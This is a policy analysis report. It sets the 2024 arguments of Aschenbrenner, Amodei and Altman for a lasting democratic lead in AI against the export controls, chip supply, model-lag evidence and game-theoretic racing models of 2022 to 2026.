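# Arguments from 2024 for a lasting democratic lead in AI, compared with events since

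## What a lead in AI meant in 2024

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, each published an argument that the United States and its allies should reach advanced artificial intelligence before China and stay ahead afterwards. Aschenbrenner and Amodei added that such a lead would let democracies bargain from strength. This report calls the plan the *democratic-lead strategy*. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all intellectual work at human level, and later superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Neither existed in 2024. The most capable AI models of the time were called frontier models, and the US government hoped its trade rules would slow China's progress towards better ones.

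### Making a frontier model

A frontier model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During pre-training, a computer processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that policies on access to computing power or data affect pre-training especially strongly, because it requires so much of both.

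This computing power, usually called compute, comes mainly from thousands of specialised chips working in parallel. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 of them in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the same report. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the biggest cluster of March 2025 at more than 200,000 AI chips, with leading chips selling for $25,000 to $60,000 each. At those prices, the chips alone would cost between $5 billion and $12 billion.

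Better methods can replace some of that spending. *Algorithmic progress* means improvements that let the same compute yield a better model. One example is V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token (a word or a piece of a word), because it routes each token to a few specialised parts of the network. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) reported that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token. Because of its design, this was nearly a tenfold saving over the 2,448 billion they gave for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token.

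The remaining input is data, which some people in 2024 expected to run short. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique of Aschenbrenner, Kannegieter (2024) cited a median estimate that good public training data would run out by 2028, and doubted that computer-generated text could easily replace it. Data affects who leads less than compute does, because developers in both countries can draw on much the same public internet.

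Running a trained model, which engineers call *inference*, also takes compute. Each answer requires chips and memory, so the amount needed grows with the number of users, and models that reason at length before answering need more per question. A country can therefore have enough chips to train a good model but too few to offer it widely. This kind of shortage was already visible in China. Lim (2024), in *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*, described firms that had too few chips to serve their customers freely.

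Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify these *open-weight* models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developer cannot revise its training choices after release or easily trace the copies. By mid-2024, Chinese and American teams were building on each other's work. Tobin and Metz reported in *China closing the AI gap with the rest of the world* that the Chinese start-up 01.AI had built on Meta's technology and that a Stanford team had built on a Chinese model.

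*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model's developer needs a large number of the stronger model's answers, which a paying customer can collect, but does not need its weights.

### The chip supply chain

Chips have to cross a border, unlike methods, weights and text, which travel over the internet. At a Harvard forum in November 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, recalled that software was "almost impossible to bottle" but that American officials thought they could constrain hardware and network performance (The Harvard Crimson, 2024).

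They had reason to think so, because very few companies can do each step of the work. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type. The high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Without fast memory, an AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, and the problem has been getting worse. Zhao and colleagues estimate that language models' memory needs grow by more than 1,000% a year, while high-speed memory capacity grows by less than 50%.

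CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the first big round of controls, identified four points along this chain where American firms held strong positions: AI chip designs, chip-design software, chipmaking machines, and the components of those machines. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, by one brokerage's estimate. Its programming software, CUDA, helped because customers find it very hard to abandon. The three leading chip-design software companies all had most of their staff in the United States. Every advanced chip factory in the world depended on American equipment, and the suppliers' engineers often worked on site to keep it running.

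That last dependence let Washington restrict sales by foreign companies as well as American ones. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, American law can cover an item made abroad if American software or machinery went into making it. A Taiwanese factory that made a forbidden chip for a Chinese customer would risk losing its supply of American tools. But China's chip plants also import Japanese and Dutch machines, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out, so lasting restrictions on chipmaking tools required allied governments to cooperate.

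### Export controls from 2022 to 2024

Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department applied them to advanced AI chips, to supercomputers in China and to the tools for making advanced chips. It gave mainly military reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the rule, cites China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance, along with its declared aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Sellers could apply for a licence, but officials would start from a presumption of denial, which CSIS called a ban in all but legal form.

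Under the rule, a chip needed a licence only if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition was meant to separate data-centre chips from those in games consoles. Link speed is a sensible criterion because a large model runs across many chips that constantly pass results to one another. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, under ideal conditions, V3 could produce at most about 67 tokens a second for a user over network links that carry 50 gigabytes a second. At 900 gigabytes a second, the limit would be around 1,200.

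The same package restricted equipment for making logic chips at 16 nanometres and below (smaller numbers mean newer generations). SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. According to CSIS, Washington had traditionally tried to stay two generations ahead, but was now trying to push China's industry below the level it had already reached.

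The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing a chip to fail one of them. It first adapted its A100 chip into the A800. In March 2023 it announced the H800, a version of its flagship H100. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the H800, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. An industry source quoted in Asia Financial's *Nvidia Tweaks Another Flagship AI Chip for Export to China* described the slower link as the main difference. Zhao and colleagues, whose company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, put the link's speed at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 900. The changes were legal, since Nvidia designed the chips to stay within the rule's published limit.

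The department fixed the rule a year later, in October 2023, by dropping link speed from the test. It had concluded that the adapted chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability, according to CSET's guide to the update. The new test uses a score called *total processing performance*, roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. This is equivalent to the old speed limit, since 300 trillion operations a second times 16 bits gives a score of 4,800. A chip that scores as little as 1,600 also needs a licence if it has at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. This density test was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same power from a larger number of smaller chips. Officials said that the revised rule would cover the A800 and H800, Export Compliance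 Daily reported.

The update also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. But Chinese firms could still rent advanced chips from cloud providers abroad, and they kept the chips they had already bought. CSET expected them to rely on those stockpiles for a while.

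On 2 December 2024 the department turned to the parts and tools that China would need to make its own AI chips. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and it added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. By then it was stating the AI aim outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives two main objectives: to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and to impair the growth of a Chinese chip industry that can manage without foreign suppliers. Starting in 2025, Washington again rewrote the rules on selling finished chips.

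### Three meanings of a lead

When people say that one country is ahead in AI, they may mean that it has better models. The natural measure of that lead is the *lag*, the time between an American model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model matching it.

A lead in AI could also mean having more compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* said the United States had about three times as many AI chips as China, and a wider lead after adjusting for quality. But it argued that national totals mattered less than whether China could gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to keep up. It judged that China could match training runs on the scale of the roughly 100,000 chips that Elon Musk's xAI had in Memphis. This argument is persuasive for training a single model but weaker for inference, where millions of users, or millions of copies of a model at work, draw on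 the whole national stock of chips.

A lead in AI can also mean wider use. According to an article in China Leadership Monitor, forecasters pay too much attention to which country makes the breakthroughs and too little to how far a technology spreads through an economy. A country can easily lead in one and not the other. Tobin and Metz reported that in July 2024 the Chinese company Kuaishou was offering its video generator to users worldwide, while OpenAI had demonstrated a similar system, Sora, but had not released it to the public. The democratic-lead strategy depends chiefly on better models and more compute, so "lead" refers to those from here on.

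### How the race looked in mid-2024

In the first half of 2024, well-placed people tended to put the American lead in models at two years or more. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in April that Chinese companies were "possibly two years behind" and that the chip controls had hurt Alibaba's cloud business (Le, 2024, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*). In May, Eric Schmidt said "two or three years, probably", and called that an eternity (Analytics India Magazine). Both men were giving impressions, and neither seems to have offered a way to measure the lead.

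Test scores from the same months are hard to reconcile with a gap that wide. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), from another Washington think tank, reproduced the results of SuperCLUE, a broad test of ability in Chinese. In April the best American model scored 79 and the best Chinese one 73. In June the figures were 81 and 77, and Alibaba's Qwen2 tied with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for second place. Qwen2 also finished two points above the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI had released about two months earlier. Testing in Chinese presumably helped the Chinese models, and a few points on one leaderboard can't be reliably converted into months, but a two-year lag should have produced a larger difference in scores.

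Other signs favoured the United States. ITIF counted 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones in 2023, though it thought China was likely to catch up despite the controls. Yiran Chen, an engineer at Duke University, told Tobin and Metz that Chinese companies were good at replicating and improving what America already had, but less good at inventing something entirely new.

Later figures suggest that the two-year estimates were already going out of date when people made them. According to Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracks the field, the American advantage on two widely used tests, one of general knowledge and one of programming, shrank from double digits in 2023 to near parity in 2024. Some of that convergence may be an artefact, since scores bunch together when the best models approach full marks. But the gap was narrowing, and by July 2026 DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats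 up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put the lag at just a few months. Schmidt had changed position much sooner. The Harvard Crimson reported that at Harvard in November 2024, half a year after speaking of an eternity, he said that limiting China's hardware had "worked for a while" and that Chinese firms now appeared to have put together enough chips.

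## What lab leaders and insiders argued

The three texts behind the democratic-lead strategy appeared within five months in 2024. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, came out in June. Altman followed in July with an opinion article in the Washington Post. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October. That long essay is mostly about what AI could do for health, poverty and work, and only a few paragraphs cover the strategy towards rival powers.

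Aschenbrenner made by far the fullest case. He said he based it on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, so his time at OpenAI gives it less authority than one might think. Altman and Amodei ran companies that could profit if the US government held back Chinese competitors or helped to build data centres.

### Why a few years would matter so much

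Aschenbrenner extended three trends to argue that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The compute behind leading models was growing about threefold a year, and algorithmic progress was making that compute about three times as effective each year. He expected "effective compute", which combines the two, to grow some 100,000 times in the four years to the end of 2027. The two rates compound to only about 10,000, so reaching 100,000 would require faster growth than he gives in his summary. The third trend was "unhobbling", his term for fixing obvious limits on what a model can do, for example by giving it tools. He expected this to turn chatbots into agents that could work much like remote employees. Hundreds of millions of copies of these models would then do AI research, and might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.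 In such an *intelligence explosion*, a country a few months ahead could have vastly superhuman systems while its rival still had roughly human-level ones.

Aschenbrenner made the military part of the argument in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*, which relied heavily on the example of the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in AI would become a lead of 20 or 30 years in weapons, about the same as the coalition's over Iraq. He thought this would probably be enough even to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them. Better sensors would find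 the submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and missile defences would stop any remaining missiles.

The comparison is incomplete, though, because the coalition had already built its better weapons in large numbers and trained people to use them, whereas a country that leads in AI has at first only a faster way of inventing things. Aschenbrenner expected rapidly multiplying robot factories to close this gap, but he admitted that unknown frictions could slow all this down. Amodei was also less sure about nuclear weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he allowed that nuclear deterrence might still work against a country with far better AI, but thought the stakes too high to rely on it.

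In 2024 Amodei's main worry was repression. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to inherently favour democracy or peace, and he pointed out that it would probably improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats already depend on. He therefore thought democracies needed the upper hand when "powerful AI", his preferred term for something like AGI, arrived. Aschenbrenner similarly feared that perfectly obedient machines could make a dictatorship permanent, because dictators would no longer need soldiers and police who might refuse an order.

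Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for the sake of safety. Nobody knew how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and he thought developers might have to pause for perhaps six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of their compute from improving models to making them safe. The United States could do either with a lead of about two years, but a lead of two months would leave it no margin, because every week of caution would bring China closer to overtaking it.

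Aschenbrenner considered a safety treaty as an alternative and dismissed it as fanciful. He thought an AI treaty would be just as fragile as near-total nuclear disarmament, since a government that broke it could be decisively ahead within months. When Washington and Moscow cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. Had both gone down to almost none, a small secret programme could have let one side overwhelm the other.

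The case for racing and the case against a treaty both depend on the premise that a lead of a few months would be decisive. If it would not be, a country would gain less by cheating on a treaty and lose less by falling slightly behind, so both cases would be weaker. In 2024 the premise was a conjecture about how fast AI could improve itself.

### What could keep the lead or lose it

Aschenbrenner did not think the American lead was safe. He judged Chinese models at the time to be at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. *Situational Awareness* warns against concluding from this and from the chip controls that there was nothing to worry about, as he thought many people had. He expected an enormous Chinese effort once the government took AGI seriously, and he saw a fairly clear way for it to succeed, by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms.

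Chinese factories could already make chips at 7 nanometres, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. By his figures, Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $17,000 and performed much like an A100, while Nvidia's newer H100 was perhaps three times as good and sold for $20,000 to $25,000. The Chinese chip therefore provided between two-fifths and half as much computing per dollar. He thought China could accept this, because manufacturing the chips is only a small part of a data centre's cost. He was much less sure how many such chips China could make. But he expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States' entire capacity.

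Aschenbrenner argued that American laboratories were ahead in methods, and guessed that within a few years this lead could be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. But he thought their security was so poor that China could steal the methods. Some people thought stolen ideas would be of little use without their developers' practical know-how. Aschenbrenner replied that Chinese engineers already knew how to run large training jobs, and that someone could explain the missing recipe in an hour-long call. He warned that the laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, by some time between June 2025 and June 2026, unless they locked down first.

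That warning has a date and a condition, but it is hard to check. A successful thief has good reason to keep quiet, and a Chinese laboratory that reproduces an American method may have stolen it, read about it or worked it out independently. Even if no theft had come to light by June 2026, that would not show he was wrong.

Amodei put far more weight on chips. In January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, he published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that the release continued a steady fall in costs and was no reason to drop the controls. When a better method halves the cost of a given level of ability, he argued, companies spend the same money or more on a more capable model rather than buying half as many chips. He therefore expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to still require millions of chips and at least tens of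 billions of dollars. He thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Several American companies would certainly have that many chips by then, Amodei argued, so the outcome depended on whether China would too. If it did, the world would be *bipolar*, with powerful AI in both countries, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses, backed by a huge industrial base. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and the world would be *unipolar*, at least for a time. He said this temporary lead might become durable, because AI can help to build better AI.

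He called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips. He thought they could work because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but would find $10 billion much harder to hide and $100 billion harder still. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. At that price, a million chips would cost $20 billion, twice the amount he thought would be much harder to hide.

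Amodei's forecast is easier to test than most in this debate. It fails if a Chinese laboratory builds powerful AI without millions of chips, or if China gets the chips and still can't build it. If nobody has powerful AI by the end of 2027, he was wrong about the date. It is unclear whether renting counts as "getting" chips, since a Chinese company can rent American chips in another country and train a model on them without importing anything.

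The two men also disagreed about Chinese chips. Aschenbrenner thought 7-nanometre chips were good enough and that China might have ample compute within a few years. Amodei said China's own chips would not compete with American ones any time soon, and his whole forecast depends on that. If Aschenbrenner was right, export controls could make China's effort more expensive, but the lead would depend mostly on keeping secrets.

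Altman's article was more a set of proposals than an argument. He said the only choice was between a world in which the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and one in which authoritarian governments used the technology to entrench their power. He wanted American companies to protect their models and data centres much better against hacking and theft, and government and industry to build far more data centres and power plants. He also wanted Washington to clarify how its export controls and foreign-investment rules would apply as AI systems spread around the world, and countries to find new ways of agreeing on norms for AI, perhaps through a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency or ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses.

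Altman wanted a continuing dialogue with China as part of that work on norms. He did not say that China would talk only if it were losing, or predict what a lead would force it to concede. Most of what he wrote is advice, so it can't turn out true or false.

### What the lead would buy

Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was so far ahead that everyone could see it would win. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would agree to safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He thought they would accept because they would have no better option. His precedent was the nuclear non-proliferation system, backed by American military power, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for forgoing the bomb.

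Aschenbrenner knew that the timing of the offer was delicate. A government that can see it is about to lose for good may prefer to attack the winner's data centres while it still can, and he expected the incentives for a first strike to be tremendous. He meant the offer partly to prevent such an attack. It has to come after China has given up hope of winning but before it has decided to strike, and he did not explain how the US government would recognise that moment.

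Amodei proposed what he called the *entente strategy*, in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in AI's benefits (the "carrot") to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain and giving up the competition.

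At best, he hoped, the result would be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and many people in the West concluded that liberal democracy had won for good. He hedged heavily, calling the strategy his "current guess" and saying that the advantage might be only temporary and that balancing carrot and stick would require extraordinarily wise decisions.

Despite their similarities, the two offers would look quite different to Beijing. Under Aschenbrenner's, the United States would guarantee that it would stay out of China's internal affairs. Amodei hoped that democracies would use their better AI to open information channels that autocracies could not censor, and that ordinary people would have AI tools for undermining repressive governments. A ruling party concerned above all with staying in power might tolerate Aschenbrenner's terms. Under Amodei's, it would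 have to accept military inferiority and then a growing threat to its rule at home. He did not explain why the party would prefer this to continuing the race from behind, which is a serious gap because his plan ends with the adversary agreeing to the deal.

The name "entente strategy" came from the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its research for the US government. Amodei wrote in a footnote that it was the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that laid out roughly the same strategy, but RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title. The physicist Max Tegmark, who in *The AGI Entente Delusion* called the plan fundamentally flawed and against American interests, also attributed the term to RAND.

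The work RAND did publish is more cautious. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) set out six possible strategies and ended with early steps they thought the government would not regret under any of them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommended measures to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whichever course its development took, and expressly did not offer a strategy for winning the race. RAND's name therefore adds little support to the entente strategy as Amodei described it.

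### Six claims and four verdicts

Despite their differences, Aschenbrenner and Amodei made much the same argument. They argued that denying China the best chips helps the United States and its allies keep their models ahead of China's, which gives them time and strength to bargain with. Altman endorsed the early steps of this argument but left out the bargaining.

Neither man resolved a tension in this chain of reasoning. Time that a leading country spends on safety shrinks the lead it hopes to bargain with. A country that begins two years ahead and stops for six months is then only 18 months ahead. Aschenbrenner spoke of "cashing in" parts of the lead, but he did not say how much the United States would need to have left when it made its offer.

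The table divides the strategy into six claims that evidence can support or weaken. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, a *conditional forecast* is about what will happen if something else does, and a *recommendation* is about what governments should do.

| Claim | What its authors said | Kind | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead lasts | The United States stays well ahead if its laboratories guard their secrets (Aschenbrenner) and may stay ahead if China lacks chips (Amodei) | Conditional forecast | The lag between American and Chinese models |
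| Compute secures it | Powerful AI takes millions of chips, so a country without them cannot build it (Amodei) | Forecast | Whether the quality of models follows the supply of chips |
| Denial works | Well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting millions of chips (Amodei) | Conditional forecast | Chips that Chinese companies make, buy, smuggle or rent |
| A coalition forms | Democracies should share AI's benefits with countries that join them and isolate the rest (Amodei) | Recommendation | Agreements that set terms for joining |
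| Government takes charge | The US government has some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | Forecast | Whether such a project exists |
| The rival comes to terms | China accepts a deal once an American win is clear (Aschenbrenner) or once the coalition has isolated it (Amodei) | Conditional forecast | Concessions that China would not otherwise have made |

Each claim can receive one of four verdicts. A claim is *borne out* if the predicted result has happened. It is *contradicted* if its date has passed, or its condition has held, and something else has happened. The verdict is *condition not met* if a forecast's condition did not come true, so nobody knows whether the forecast would have been right. A claim is *not yet due* if its date or triggering event still lies ahead. The coalition is a recommendation, so its verdict concerns the result Amodei expected, and the condition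 is that governments took his advice.

"Condition not met" is a generous verdict on a forecast, and a strategy shouldn't need it too often. Suppose strict controls would have kept China far behind, but no government was willing to enforce them for long. Every conditional forecast could then be correct, and the strategy would still have failed because it depended on something governments would not do. Anyone recommending a policy has to judge both whether governments will carry it out and what would follow if they did.

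### What changed by 2026

Amodei continued to support export controls on chips. After DeepSeek's release, ChinaTalk, an interview series about China and technology, asked him how he could favour them when people concerned with AI safety had warned for years against a race. He answered that the two views were not really opposed, because he was worried about a race between equally matched countries. A year later, as the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, he called the sales "crazy" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). His forecast of a unipolar world depended on the controls that the administration was now loosening.

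Amodei did become more worried about democracies themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month, he still wanted to arm democratic governments with AI and deny chips to China, but he now warned that those governments could turn it on their own people. He thought the usual safeguards might fail because AI needs so few human operators, and he noted that some democracies were already letting those safeguards erode. He argued that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether.

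In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found Amodei's 2026 essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. That is fair on chips and the coalition, but in 2024 Amodei treated democratic control of powerful AI largely as the solution. By 2026 he ranked democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, on his list of those who might misuse it to seize power.

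In 2024 Aschenbrenner called a two-year lead healthy and a two-month lead no margin at all. In May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper with one scenario in which democracies are far ahead in that year and one in which China is close behind. Anthropic put American models "at least several months ahead", which is closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years. It said that a lead of 12 to 24 months was still possible if the government stopped chip smuggling, restricted Chinese use of data centres abroad and cracked down on distillation. It argued that such a lead would give the United States significant leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

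In June 2026 Amodei restated his coalition proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression. Countries that were not natural allies could join if they met the same standards. Amodei expressed only a weaker hope that adversaries would eventually take the bargain. He wrote that ideally the whole world would join, but that even if it didn't, the coalition would leave democracies best placed to "contain and outcompete" the regimes outside it. As he describes it, this version can succeed without any agreement from adversaries, whereas the entente strategy had ended with them giving up the competition.

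In the same essay, Amodei called for binding safety rules at home. He had previously asked mostly for laws requiring companies to disclose their tests and precautions, but he now wanted a system like the one for aircraft, in which qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of compute and the government can block its release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and AI that speeds up its own development. He wrote that he changed his mind because of evidence that the dangers had arrived, above all the ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in software.

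Mandatory tests can delay a release, and during 2026 leaders of American AI companies also publicly supported slowing AI development itself. This is consistent with the 2024 arguments, since Aschenbrenner valued a lead largely because it would let the United States slow down when it had to. But if the American lead in 2026 was only several months, a pause of the length he had imagined would have used up most or all of it.

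## Theories of racing, sabotage and deterrence

The democratic-lead strategy assumes that a country can win a race to AGI and then use its lead before losing it. Critics attacked both parts of that assumption within a year of Aschenbrenner's essays. Max Tegmark denied that anyone could win the race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a rival would wreck the leader's project before it was finished. Both arguments concern incentives and rest on payoffs and probabilities that nobody has been able to measure.

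### Whether anyone can win

Tegmark published *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's essay, and called the entente a "suicide race". In such a race, whichever country finishes first brings disaster on both, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race at least ends up stronger than its rival. He also thought that if the West scaled up quickly, China was virtually certain to respond by doing the same, and that both would cut corners on safety.

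This argument assumes that companies will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, but not that they will do so by a particular date. Tegmark pointed out that forecasts of AGI had moved from decades away to a few years away, while controlling it had proved harder than many researchers expected. He argued that most work on making models safe only trained them not to say harmful things, which he compared to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. That is a fair demand, but the lack of a convincing plan in 2024 doesn't show that nobody will have one in time. Amodei and Aschenbrenner accepted that people might lose control of AGI but thought it less likely than Tegmark did.

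Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) used payoff tables in *Against racing to AGI* to show how much depends on such judgements. The table below gives their estimate of how supporters of racing see one country's payoffs, followed by their own corrected figures. Tegmark assigned no numbers, but his claim fits easily on the same scale.

| What happens | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Tegmark's suicide race |
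|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the supporters' numbers, racing gets a country 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lowered the value of a mutual race to 1 because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including war and loss of control. They lowered the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner might not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. A country then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

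Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion depends on mutual restraint being better for a country than racing alone. They meant only the order of the payoffs to count, so if racing alone were even slightly better, racing would again be the best choice whatever the rival did. Racing also remains the best reply to a rival that is certain to race, because its payoff is 1 rather than 0. They took no position on what a country should do if it knew its rival would race. They thought no government could be certain of that, and that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to follow.

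The same table shows that Tegmark and Aschenbrenner disagreed about treaties because they disagreed about whether a country could keep control of its AGI. With the supporters' numbers, Aschenbrenner was right to expect cheating, since a country that cheats gets 4 instead of 3. With Tegmark's, no country has a reason to cheat, because it would destroy itself along with everyone else. Taking the numbers literally, suppose that racing alone is worth 4 if the country keeps control of its AGI and 0 if it doesn't. A government then expects to gain from breaking the treaty only if it puts its chance of keeping control above three-quarters.

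A treaty would work only if both governments were more pessimistic than that and each believed the other was too. An overconfident government would treat its rival's restraint as a chance to get ahead. This part of Aschenbrenner's objection holds even if Tegmark is right about the danger.

Tegmark's own proposal was meant to avoid the problem of trust. He wanted countries to go "full steam ahead" with *tool AI*, which he defined as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Each government would set binding safety standards for its own sake, as it does for drugs and aircraft. AGI would stay on hold until a developer could give a quantitative guarantee of safety, much as jet engine makers must show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Once the United States and China both had such standards, he expected them to align them and press other countries to follow.

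The plan appeals mainly because neither government would have to trust the other at the start. But a government will adopt the standards out of self-interest only if it already accepts Tegmark's premise about control. The boundary is also hard to enforce, because a perfectly controllable tool that is good at programming could help someone build an AGI that nobody can control.

### How a close race affects caution

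The idea that competitors cut corners when they are closely matched predates this debate. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expressed it in a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

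A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is lower. At full enmity, a lead of 0.25 means a 75% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.5 reduces it to 50%. Halving the enmity has the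 same effect as doubling the lead.

This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a country needs a comfortable margin to be careful. But he and Amodei left open how a country can use up its lead on safety and still bargain with it, and the model makes that problem more acute. At full enmity, the leader in the model uses its entire lead on safety, slowing down until a runner-up that took no precautions would draw level. Isolating a rival until it gives up competing will probably increase enmity, so the leader will need a bigger lead to be equally careful.

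If the two leading teams are both American, even a very long lead over China does not make them more cautious in this model unless they can agree to slow down together. Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster. With open information, full enmity and *μ* at 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five.

The model's most surprising result is that more information can raise the chance of disaster, because a team that knows its rival is close has a reason to take risks. In one case, two teams are at full enmity and *μ* is set to 2, which makes capability count for more than cutting corners. The chance of disaster is then zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

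In this simplified model, capabilities never change, nobody can steal or copy anything, and a team that is behind can respond only by taking fewer precautions. A government losing a real race would have other options.

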